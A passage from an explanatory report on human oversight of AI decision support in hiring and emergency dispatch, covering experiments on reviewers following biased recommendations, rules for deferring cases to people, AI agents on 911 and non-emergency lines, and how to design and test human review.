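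Participants' opinions of the AI only partly protected them from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor still followed them to a large extent when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs. Among those who said the recommendations weren't important to them, choices changed by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched a common stereotype, but by 49% when it went against one. This exploratory analysis suggests that people are better at resisting a bias they recognise, and Wilson and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied less on biased recommendations once they had noticed the bias.

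### Taking an implicit association test first

About half the participants took an implicit association test before the screening, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly a person sorts words and pictures related to race and social status, and some employers use it in bias training. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for the well-paid jobs, and about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates for the poorly paid ones. The University of Washington describes this as a 13% drop in bias.

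The evidence that taking the test first changed people's choices is limited. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the direct comparisons between people who took the test first and people who took it last was significant. The estimates also average over all the scenarios, including those with no AI or a neutral one, so the test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them rely less on the machine. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices. People who had just sorted words by race could also have guessed what the researchers were studying.

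### Limits of the résumé experiment

The experiment's most important limit is that the résumés were matched, so all four candidates were equally good. Participants needed some way to break the tie, and they could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. Using a recommendation this way is reasonable in any single case. The unfairness appears only across many cases, and each participant saw just three sets of recommendations, one of them neutral. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose a clearly weaker candidate because a machine recommended him.

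But such ties are common in real screening, where dozens of applicants may look similar on paper. A reviewer who overrides the machine only when it picks someone clearly worse will reproduce its preferences among similar applicants.

Most participants had little or no hiring experience. Professional recruiters might know the jobs better, though they would often have less than a minute for each résumé. In 15% of the original scenarios, participants chose the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded those answers. They also dropped 429 decisions because of a mistake in how often the AI recommended each group in the first wave of the experiment. All the candidates were men, so the results don't cover gender bias.

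### Professionals with a fair machine and an unfair one

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a similar test on people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany in summer 2023.

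The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier done as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to, based on gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score. Professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had done more sums or returned more money.

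The researchers randomly assigned a third of the professionals to work alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser degree. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

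Unlike the American participants, these professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but they earned no more than those who worked alone.

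The professionals' independence didn't prevent discrimination. Those who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the bias by nationality did not. With the generic AI, the professionals favoured men and Germans. Even a grade that has little influence on each choice can reverse the average preference if choices are fairly balanced to begin with, because it shifts them in the same direction every time a man competes with a woman.

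The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with either AI as without one, so they added their own biases to the machine's instead of correcting it. Kaya and Bogers, whose study comes next, cite an experiment with a similar result, in which reviewers given gender-balanced lists still favoured one gender in some professions.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation, and said they rarely learned whether a decision had been right.

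The study differs from real hiring, which involves reading CVs rather than a table of six characteristics, and choosing people for a job rather than for their speed at sums. The AI systems may also have been less accurate than they appeared, because the researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test.

### Recruiters who also search for themselves

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence from real recruitment. It covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a recruiter searches more than 180,000 CVs and contacts about 20 people. Since 2023, a program has first offered the recruiter 100 suggestions, which she can read or skip. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

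Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio:

ratio = share of available women whom recruiters contacted ÷ share of available men whom they contacted

A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from a recruiter, and a lower ratio means women were less likely to.

| How Jobindex chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The program's top suggestions, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.70 |
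| Recruiter skipped the suggestions and searched alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiter read the suggestions: people she picked from them | 0.79 |
| Recruiter read the suggestions: people she then found by searching | 0.88 |
| Recruiter read the suggestions: everyone she contacted | 0.85 |

The recruiters corrected part of the program's imbalance. In the vacancies where they read the suggestions, the ratio was 0.71 among the program's top choices and 0.79 among the people the recruiters picked from its list. Both figures cover the same vacancies, so differences between jobs can't explain the gap.

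Kaya and Bogers also conclude that recruiters and the program together were more balanced than either alone, with a ratio of 0.85 compared with 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the program's suggestions. This is less certain because recruiters chose when to read the suggestions, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy looked. The program's own top choices were slightly more balanced in the vacancies where recruiters read them (0.71) than overall (0.70), which implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 in the rest. Much of the 0.04 gap could therefore come from a different mix of jobs. The paper also gives the gap as 0.063, which doesn't match its averages.

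The ratio treats every CV in the database as equally suitable, so a value closer to 1 shows more equal contact but not necessarily better choices. It varies widely by occupation, from 0.37 in telecommunications to well above 2 for medical secretaries. Jobindex has no data on whom employers hired, but more balanced lists got slightly more positive replies from candidates, so the balance had no visible downside.

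It is unclear why the recruiters were more balanced than the program. Kaya and Bogers think that closer attention helps, because the ratio rose from 0.69 among the CVs that recruiters looked at to 0.81 among the people they contacted. They also suggest that recruiters may aim for a varied list, though that would be hard to do deliberately when the search results hide gender. Recruiters may instead give credit for experience that the program overlooks. Kaya works for Jobindex, and only he had access to the data.

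Unlike the participants in the résumé experiment, these recruiters could search the whole database for people the machine had left out, and they found their most balanced group of candidates this way. A reviewer who sees only a shortlist can remove people from it but cannot find the woman ranked 140th.

### Why reviewers followed and dispatchers often didn't

The American participants copied a biased machine in up to nine out of ten choices, while Copenhagen dispatchers seemed to wait until they were convinced themselves before acting on an alert. But Swedish dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the program had marked in 81% of cases, and the European professionals hardly followed their machine. Differences between the tasks explain these results better than the idea that recruiters trust machines more than emergency staff do, although researchers have tested only a few of those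 differences.

| Possible explanation | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the advice | Yes, among recruiters. Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the 85% machine more than the 75% one. Nobody varied accuracy in the dispatch trials. |
| Difficulty of the choice | Yes, in other settings. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on AI less often when the task was easy. |
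| Feeling responsible for the result | Partly. Malin and colleagues' reminder made no significant difference to students in a mock task. |
| Experience in the job | Partly. Experienced recruiters relied less on the machine, but nobody can assign experience at random. |
| Cost of following bad advice | Not in these experiments. |
| Learning the outcome | Not in these experiments. Dell'Acqua gave all his recruiters the same feedback. |
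| What happens if the person does nothing | Not in these experiments. |

Accuracy probably explains a good deal of the difference. Five in six of the Copenhagen program's alerts were false, so a dispatcher who doubted one was usually right. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew that their machine was right at least three times in four. Participants in the résumé experiment had no way to learn how accurate theirs was, and its recommendations always looked sensible because it never recommended the unqualified candidate.

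The dispatcher also had her own evidence, as she could ask the caller whether the patient was breathing. A participant looking at four equally good résumés had no other evidence. The Swedish dispatchers had some evidence of their own, but not enough to do much better than chance. The European professionals had real differences between applicants to judge, and earned more if they judged well. That may be why they trusted their own judgment, although in their case it was a mistake.

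Following bad advice also has different consequences in the two fields. A dispatcher who accepts a false alert ties up a crew and learns of the mistake when they report back. A recruiter who accepts a poor ranking still gets a full day of interviews, so she may not notice the mistake.

What happens when a person does nothing may matter as much as any of these. A dispatcher who carries on as before ignores the alert, whereas a recruiter who carries on as before, reading from the top and stopping when she has enough people, follows the ranking without deciding to. Malin and colleagues cite experiments in which people paid more attention to whichever option was the default. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, which would require giving recruiters the same recommendations in two forms, as a ranked list and as alerts that each recruiter must accept.

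## Dividing cases between the machine and a person

When a recruiter works from a ranked list, the ranking in practice determines which applications she opens, even if her employer expects her to judge every applicant. The employer could instead choose openly which applications a person sees. Under *deferral*, the machine decides the cases it handles well and passes the rest to a person. Researchers have tested deferral much less than the usual arrangement, in which a person reviews every answer.

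### When a machine should pass a case on

The rule compares two costs:

pass the case on if the machine's expected loss > the person's expected loss + the cost of the person's time

Expected loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it does. Suppose a missed emergency does 10 units of harm and a program estimates a 90% chance that a call isn't urgent. If the program settles the call, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. A clinician would miss an emergency on 2% of such calls, a loss of 0.2, and the four minutes she spends count as another 0.3, for a total of 0.5. The program should therefore pass the call on. It should settle the call itself only when it estimates at least a 95% chance that the call isn't urgent.

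The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the original version in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it further in 1970. His machine could reject a smudged letter instead of guessing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong guess and t for a rejection, the machine should reject whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − t. With t at 0.2, it guesses only when that chance is at least 80%.

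Chow's *reject option* assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, whoever handles the case afterwards. But a person may do badly on the same cases that are hard for the machine, such as an emergency call with almost no audible speech. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed *learning to defer*, which trains the machine on the past decisions of the person who will receive its difficult cases. The machine can then keep a difficult case if the person usually gets such cases wrong. They tested the idea with simulated decision-makers.

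Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag simplified the training in 2020 by treating "pass it to a person" as one more answer the model can give. They proved that, with enough data, their method leads to the best division of cases. A model trained this way can also become less accurate on the cases that people handle well and more accurate on the others. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes methods that learn when to pass a case to a person instead of using a fixed model's answer, which suits an organisation that has already bought its software.

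This requires past cases for which both the person's decision and the right answer are known. An ambulance service can collect such records for cardiac arrests. An employer can't do so for the applicants it rejected, so the rule is harder to apply in hiring, where mistakes are also harder to notice.

### More doubtful cases than time to read them

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applications and a program that decides who goes on to a skills test. The employer also knows how often the program and a recruiter are wrong about each kind of application.

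| Kind of application | Number | Program wrong | Recruiter wrong | Errors prevented per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear record in a standard CV | 500 | 4% | 6% | −0.02 |
| Mixed record | 200 | 25% | 20% | 0.05 |
| Experience outside ordinary jobs | 150 | 40% | 16% | 0.24 |
| CV that the software misread | 50 | 44% | 10% | 0.34 |
| Almost no information | 100 | 48% | 45% | 0.03 |

The program alone would make 200 errors, and the recruiter alone would make 144. If one review counts as 0.04 of an error, the rule sends her the three middle groups, 400 applications in all. Together they would make 137 errors, and she would read fewer than half the applications.

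Now suppose she has time for only 200.

| How the employer uses 200 reviews | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At random | about 189 |
| On the applications the program is least sure about | 168 |
| On the applications where a review prevents most errors | 147 |

Her 200 reviews are best used on the misread CVs and on people with unusual experience, such as the woman who kept her family's accounts for nine years. Sending her the applications the program is least sure about would use half her time on ones that nobody can judge. Limiting the number of reviews has the same effect as raising the expected reduction in errors required for each review. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.24 of an error would pick exactly these 200.

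In a control room, the delay from passing a call to a clinician changes by the minute. If a clinician needs four minutes per call and five calls are waiting, a sixth waits 20 minutes. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* includes this delay in its rule for passing cases on, so the machine should pass on anything doubtful when the queue is empty and keep more cases as the queue grows. The machine then settles the most cases when staff are busiest, which will make many people uneasy, but otherwise a doubtful call would wait 20 minutes.

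The person's accuracy changes too. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models it as depending on how much work she has already done, and sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for her. A minimum seems useful in itself, because a clinician who saw only a handful of calls a week would get out of practice.

Most methods learn the dividing rule from old records, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). A system that keeps learning while in use gets the right answer only for the cases it passes to a person. This is the selective labels problem again, now in the cases the machine decides, so people need to check some of those too.

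Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, work out how to spread a limited number of human checks over different types of case:

checks for a type of case ∝ √(importance × difficulty ÷ cost of one check)

Difficulty here means how much people's answers vary after accounting for the AI's prediction. Suppose a mistake about a car crash matters 100 times as much as a mistake about a request for records, a crash call takes four times as long to check, and both are equally difficult. Staff should then check five crash calls for every records request, because √(100 ÷ 4) = 5.

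Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them from the checks as they come in. On artificial data, it matched the accuracy of an even spread of checks with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. Gains were larger in constructed scenarios where importance, difficulty and cost all varied, as they surely do among emergency calls. The method estimates averages, such as how often an AI is right about crashes, but does not identify which individual calls the AI got wrong.

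Whoever sets these thresholds and quotas is making a decision about applicants and patients. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI in public services, similarly argues that appointing competent reviewers isn't enough, because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them.

### Letting a machine move a case only one way

Many organisations can't measure a machine's errors well enough to use the full rule. A simpler safeguard is to let the machine act alone in only one direction. It may raise a call's urgency but not lower it, or advance an applicant but not reject one. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for distributing humanitarian aid, lets software build a queue for human review but not turn anyone down, because some mistakes waste a trip while others deprive a person of aid.

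Having a person check cases takes staff time. Suppose a program disagrees with the call-takers' urgency ratings on 150 calls a day, and would raise 50 and lower 100. Suppose also that a clinician takes four minutes to check each call.

| What the program may do alone | Calls the clinician checks | Her time per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 10 hours |
| Raise urgency | 100 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
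| Raise and lower urgency | 0 | None |

Suppose also that 10 of the 50 raises and 96 of the 100 reductions are right. If the program can raise calls alone, it finds 10 urgent patients and causes 40 unnecessary urgent responses. If it cannot lower calls alone, the clinician spends 6 hours 40 minutes of her day on the reductions and protects four patients, provided she catches all four wrong reductions.

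Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm ratio from the earlier section on overrides. If a missed case is as bad as 10 false alarms, the program needs to be right 91% of the time when it lowers a rating, and it does better than that. If a missed case is as bad as 28 false alarms, it needs to be right 96.6% of the time and falls just short. A service would have to check about 1,500 reductions to know the true rate to within one percentage point. I think the best argument for one-way rules is that a service can adopt one without knowing the rate.

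In hiring, a one-way rule saves less time because few people advance. Suppose a recruiter takes three minutes to read an application, and a program may advance 10 of 200 applicants without her review. She still reads the other 190, which takes nine and a half hours instead of ten.

One-way rules also protect people less when places are scarce. If 200 people apply for 20 interviews and the program may advance 20 of them, it has rejected the other 180 without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the employer has to reserve some interviews for people the recruiter finds herself. Emergency calls have the same problem. When only one ambulance is free, raising one patient's urgency moves the others back. And if aid workers have time to review only the first 500 households in a queue, the software has in effect turned down the 501st. The call-centre firm in the Philippines largely avoided this because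 it could make an offer to everyone who met its standard.

### AI agents on emergency and non-emergency lines

In August 2026, the *Shreveport Times* reported that New Orleans would use AI instead of people to answer 911 calls. The newspaper corrected the story, but national outlets had already repeated it, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

The real system is much narrower. Karl Fasold, who runs the Orleans Parish Communication District, the agency responsible for the city's 911 service, explains in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI* that it works only when all call-takers are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. The AI asks whether the caller is ringing about the same incident. Any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a person, according to the agency's statement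 quoted in Blaze Media's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026). A caller who says yes hears that the agency knows about the incident, and that anyone involved or with more information should stay on the line.

This is close to what the deferral rule recommends. The AI takes calls only when people's time is scarcest and the caller would otherwise be waiting. It asks one simple question, and any doubt sends the caller back to a person. The weakness is that a caller may say yes and hang up without reporting something new. Someone who sees that a passenger has stopped breathing can't tell whether earlier callers mentioned it.

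Elsewhere in the United States, AI agents mostly answer the ten-digit non-emergency numbers, which people call about noise, records or parking. The same staff often answer both these calls and 911, so a call about overgrown grass can occupy someone who could be answering an emergency call. In Lake County, Indiana, an agent called AVA handles non-emergency calls for a centre that serves 44 police, fire and ambulance agencies, and a staff member checks its work. In San Diego County, California, the sheriff's office introduced an agent called Hyper in March 2026. Police1, a news site for police officers, reports that staff spent six months testing it, partly by trying to confuse it. They then let it answer real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, and later for hours. When Hyper can't help a caller, it transfers them to the 911 operators' queue.

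| Place | What the operators report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | The AI handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about one crash; staff audited every AI call in the trial and found 100% "processed properly" | The number of calls audited and what counted as proper |
| Lake County, Indiana | Over 35,000 non-emergency calls in six months | How many the AI got wrong |
| San Diego County, California | The AI handles up to 20% of non-emergency calls; waits on that line have halved | The figures behind the halved waits, as the office is still collecting data |
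| Norfolk, Virginia | The AI handles over 40% of non-emergency calls | Any evidence of faster emergency response |
| Craighead County, Arkansas | Dispatchers' non-emergency load is down 56% | How many callers got wrong advice |

The New Orleans figures come from IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*, which leaves out the condition that all call-takers must be busy. If staff had checked 1,000 calls and found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Two Tulane University professors quoted in the article say the city doesn't explicitly tell callers that they are speaking to an AI.

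The Lake County figure is from CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. The article also attributes more than 444,000 calls so far this year to AVA, but that is probably the whole centre's total. In Norfolk, the manager expects the AI to speed up emergency response by freeing staff for urgent calls, but according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*, he gave no data showing that it has.

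All the numbers in the table come from the organisations that bought the systems. The volume figures are probably about right, because telephone software counts volume automatically. The quality figures are much less reliable, and no independent researcher appears to have measured quality at any of the five places.

The figures on how many centres use AI are also imprecise. In *Survey*, Carey (December 2026) gives a headline figure of 42% of 911 centres "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, from a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. A centre that has watched a sales demonstration might count as evaluating. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff. Use is already widespread in some places. FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in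 the Salt Lake Valley* reports that 24 of Utah's 28 centres have such a system.

### A real emergency on the wrong line

People call the non-emergency number with emergencies because they don't want to make a fuss, or because it is the one saved in their phone. Operators in several counties say their AI transfers these callers at once, but it can't do so until it recognises the emergency. When a reporter tested the agent in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, it promised a dispatcher "as soon as I know what you're calling about", according to TMJ4's *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls*.

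The clearest public example of a failure comes from Craighead County, Arkansas. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* retells a K8 News report on Lezle, an agent that answers the county's non-emergency line. Lezle at first told some people reporting car accidents to file a report online, although the county always sends an officer to a crash. Terra Summers, a dispatcher, described the error. Staff now pass such problems to administrators, who fix them or refer them to the programmer.

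Lezle also transfers a call to a dispatcher when it detects words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire". The rule only moves calls from the machine to a person, and an unnecessary transfer, such as a question about fire permits, takes only a minute of a dispatcher's time. But the rule misses callers who describe an emergency in other words. If the rider's friend in Wales had called such a line and said "she's come off her horse and she's gone very quiet", none of those words would have triggered a transfer.

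When an AI agent ends a call, it has decided that no responders are needed. If the caller has a real emergency, this is the same as lowering its urgency, which a one-way rule allows only people to do. A centre that wanted to follow such a rule strictly could let the AI end calls only on topics that can't hide an emergency, such as opening hours, and send every call about an accident, illness or dispute to a person.

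A fair assessment compares the AI with the service it replaced. Callers to San Diego County's non-emergency line could wait 20 minutes for a person. In Snohomish County, Washington, waits could reach 10 to 15 minutes, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. Someone calling those lines with chest pain waited as long as someone with a noisy neighbour. An AI that answers immediately and passes on most emergencies probably gets most of these callers to a dispatcher sooner. But callers who waited eventually reached a person, and those the AI sends to a website may not.

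Suppose 1 in 200 of Lake County's 35,000 calls was a real emergency and the AI passed on 95% of those. It would have kept about nine of the 175 emergencies from a dispatcher in six months. If staff checked 1,000 calls at random, they would have about a 23% chance of finding even one of the nine. They would do better to check every call the AI ended that was followed within the next few hours by a 911 call from the same number or address, though this would still miss callers who gave up.

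### Rejecting applicants automatically

The hiring equivalent of the non-emergency agent is usually much simpler than an AI. The application form asks whether the applicant has a driving licence or the right to work in the country, and the software rejects anyone who answers no. Recruiters call these *knockout questions*.

The deferral rule supports some automatic rejection rules. If a delivery firm can't legally employ a driver without a licence, a recruiter would also reject the application, so reading it would waste her time. The main risk is that the applicant misunderstood the question, and an "Are you sure?" screen is a simple safeguard. A bookkeeping certificate is different because it is only indirect evidence that someone can keep accounts. In the accountancy firm's example, 60% of the applicants without one would have done well. The software applies both rules equally reliably,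 but only the licence rule gives the right answer nearly every time.

Whether software should reject an applicant also depends on where it got its information. An applicant who ticks a box knows what she said, but a program that extracts her qualifications from a CV can misread them and reject her for something she never wrote. A cautious employer would let software reject people only on their answers to direct questions, and have a person check anything the program inferred.

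Nobody has reliable figures on how many applicants software rejects without a person looking. Career-advice sites often claim that software rejects 75% of résumés, but no published study appears to support this. The survey that the University of Washington cites is consistent with up to a fifth of organisations with AI hiring tools rejecting people this way, but respondents may not have counted a question about whether applicants hold a licence as AI.

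*Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, is better evidence that filters exclude good applicants. Of the executives it surveyed in the United States, Britain and Germany, 88% agreed that their companies' screening excluded qualified, highly skilled candidates who didn't match the exact criteria in the job description. This figure shows how many executives thought it happened at all, not how many applicants were affected. It also doesn't separate outright rejection from a ranking so low that no recruiter reached the application. The two are much the same for the applicant, so even an exact count of automatic rejections would understate how many people software keeps from a recruiter.

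Language models make it easy to send many more applications, which increases the pressure to reject them automatically. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that human review becomes nominal once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, and that the remedy is to limit what comes in. Its example is the research archive arXiv, which in 2026 limited each person to two submissions a month. A job site could set a similar limit on applications per person, which would leave recruiters more time for each application. Closing a vacancy after the first 300 applications also limits the volume, but it shuts out people who heard about the job late. An emergency service can't limit how many people call, so it has to add staff or have the machine handle more of the calls.

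## Designing and testing the human check

A clinician who receives the doubtful calls, or a recruiter who receives the doubtful applications, is useful only if she gets them right more often than the machine would. Whether she does depends partly on how her employer has set up the work. The employer can measure how well she does, but how often she disagrees with the machine is a poor guide, even though it is the easiest thing to count.

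### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list five conditions for effective human oversight. The 20 researchers work in fields that include computer science, psychology and law. In their account, a reviewer has to:

- have the relevant information in time to use it
- notice it among everything else on the screen
- interpret it correctly, which clear standards, training and feedback on past outcomes make easier
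- be able to act, with the authority, skill and willingness to do so
- have a practical way of acting, at a cost in time and effort that she can afford

The Copenhagen dispatchers met most of these conditions. They could question the caller and were free to ignore an alert, but the alerts included no explanation, and the dispatchers rarely saw one turn out to be right. A recruiter who reads down a ranked list until she has 20 good candidates does not meet the first condition, because she knows nothing about the applicants further down.

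Gaube and colleagues work through an example in which an AI transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's score. A hiring manager checks each interview's audio, and a tool warns her when a transcript has a high error rate. She can ignore the score and judge the applicant herself. A technician, who can stop the system, compares scores between groups of applicants over time, which the manager can't do from single cases. A compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is unfair treatment.

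Writing down these roles exposed a risk that two people assigned to oversee the AI would each leave it to the other. The warning tool could only estimate the error rate of a new interview's transcript, because calculating it requires a correct transcript for comparison, and nobody has one.

The framework is based on earlier research and expert discussion. Gaube and colleagues did not test whether organisations that meet all five conditions catch more errors.

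### Overseers who did the whole job again

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed twelve psychologists and computer scientists, all with experience of marking students' work, as they checked an AI's marking of 82 answers. The participants had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds an answer.

Most of them started re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found slow and frustrating. Afterwards they suggested checking only some answers, such as those with full marks or none, unusual ones, and those of students just below the pass mark. Some also talked about checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun, so reviewers who choose their own cases may not choose the ones that matter most.

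The participants then designed screens for the job. Two groups chose not to ask for an "accept" or "reject" on every answer, so that they wouldn't slip back into marking everything. Some groups added reminders to take a break or stop, and one participant wanted to start with the answers the AI was least confident about, "where they need me most". Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on job design into twelve points for designers to consider, including a clear role, a manageable workload and feedback on the effect of each intervention.

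The study shows what 12 people wanted but did not measure whether their screens helped anyone find more errors. Marking everything again isn't always a mistake. Some participants felt they owed it to students to have a person assess their work. An employer that has promised applicants a human decision on every application has to pay someone to read them all, while one that has promised only a check on the machine can have someone read a sample.

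### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

An obvious way to keep a reviewer independent is to make her record her own judgement before she sees the machine's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with clinicians diagnosing test cases, compared this order with the reverse.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians who judged first, then saw the AI's opinion | 82% |
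| Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| The AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). So judging first didn't make these clinicians more accurate, and it may have made them less willing to take good advice.

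*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that confident people tend to keep their answers even when they are wrong. In 206 cases where a participant's first answer differed from the AI's, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 0.58, after controlling for whether each answer was right. Someone with an even chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if she were one point more confident. The analysis was unplanned and included only 27 people.

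Judging first is more useful for measurement. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that an observer can't infer reliance when a person's first answer matches the machine's, because she might have followed it or simply agreed. When the two differ and one of them is right, there are four possible results:

| | She keeps her answer | She switches to the machine's |
|---|---|---|
| She was right at first | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
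| The machine was right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the machine |

A recruiter who takes three minutes to read an application would need ten hours to judge all 200 before seeing any scores, and the employer would lose the time the ranking was meant to save. Judging a random sample of 30 would take her an hour and a half. A dispatcher can't delay an alert to write down her opinion first, but the software can record what she had already entered when the alert appeared, without taking any of her time.

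### Reasons and second readers

Many systems could ask for a reason when a person overrides the machine. If agreeing takes one click and overriding takes a paragraph, a tired reviewer has an incentive to agree. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study, hotline staff resisted wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override them, but the study didn't compare this requirement with a rule that made overriding easy.

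Requiring a reason for agreeing as well would remove the bias, but recruiters who had to write hundreds of reasons a day would soon start copying the same phrases. An employer could ask for reasons on all overrides and a random sample of agreements. There is little evidence that having to give reasons makes people more careful. In Malin and colleagues' experiment, telling participants that they would have to justify their choices had no significant effect on how many applicants' pages they opened. Reasons are more certain to help the software's developers, who could fix the error if twenty recruiters wrote that the software had filed bookkeeping experience under "retail".

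A second reader gives some protection against one person's lapse. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested radiologists who reviewed a first opinion on breast scans from either another radiologist or an AI. The reviewers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion when it came from the AI. Their final decisions were still less accurate when the AI went first, because the AI raised more false alarms. In a population where 0.6% of women have cancer, 20.8% of women would be called back with an AI first reader, compared with 16.8% with a human one.

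The cohort had only 220 women, 95 of them with cancer. If people do defer to colleagues more than to machines, two recruiters who see each other's marks provide a weaker check than two who mark separately. An employer with several days can easily hide each recruiter's marks from the other. On an emergency line, a second person can help during the call only if she is already listening, as the Welsh critical-care clinicians sometimes are. Otherwise the second check has to come after the call, when it can still prompt a call back.

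### What time pressure does

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts judged half of the images under a time limit. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one kind of genetic test requires.

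The AI improved the experts' estimates overall. But in about 7% of the assessments made with it, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong estimate. That figure counts all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the experts accepted more than 7% of the AI's errors. However, the AI may not have caused all of these changes, because the experts never repeated the task without it, and some would probably have changed their answers after two weeks anyway.

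The time limit made these reversals worse, with final estimates further from the truth, but not more common. The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own, and more weight when they were short of time. More experienced experts relied on it less.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also found that people under time pressure relied more on the AI's advice and were slightly less accurate. Participants whose own money was at risk took 40% longer over their first decision, but they used the advice less well and were less accurate overall. An employer who fines reviewers for missed errors might get slower reviewing without better results.

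Other experiments that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people instead relied on machines less when time was short. The Copenhagen dispatchers, who seemed to wait until they were convinced, fit that pattern better. Pathologists had to give some figure before the time ran out, and the AI's was already on the screen. A dispatcher who is short of time can carry on with her questions without acting on the alert. If that explains the difference, time pressure pushes people towards whatever takes the least effort, and designers should check which response that is on each screen.

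### Workload, training and what fits each setting

Gaube and colleagues note that people are poor at staying alert through long periods of passive monitoring, and that targets that reward quick approval undermine the check. These are good reasons for keeping review turns short and limiting cases per shift, but the best turn length for reviewing AI recommendations is unknown. Mixing reviewing with ordinary casework is probably better than a full day of either, and it keeps people in practice.

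Evidence that training helps is weak so far. The implicit association test that Wilson and colleagues gave before screening had an uncertain effect, and general warnings that a machine can be wrong give no information about when it is. Practice on cases with known answers is more promising, because reviewers learn which mistakes the machine makes.

| Design | Recruiter with days | Dispatcher with seconds |
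|---|---|---|
| Own judgement first | Mark a random sample before seeing the scores | Software records what she had entered when the alert appeared |
| Reasons | A sentence for each override and for some agreements | A code from a short list, after the call |
| Second reader | A colleague marks separately | A colleague already on the call, or a review soon afterwards |
| Workload limit | A cap on applications per day | Relief staff, and fewer false alerts |
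| Training | Past applications with known results | Recorded calls with known diagnoses |

### Losing the skill

Reviewers who stop doing the task themselves may gradually lose the ability to judge the machine's work. The best recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

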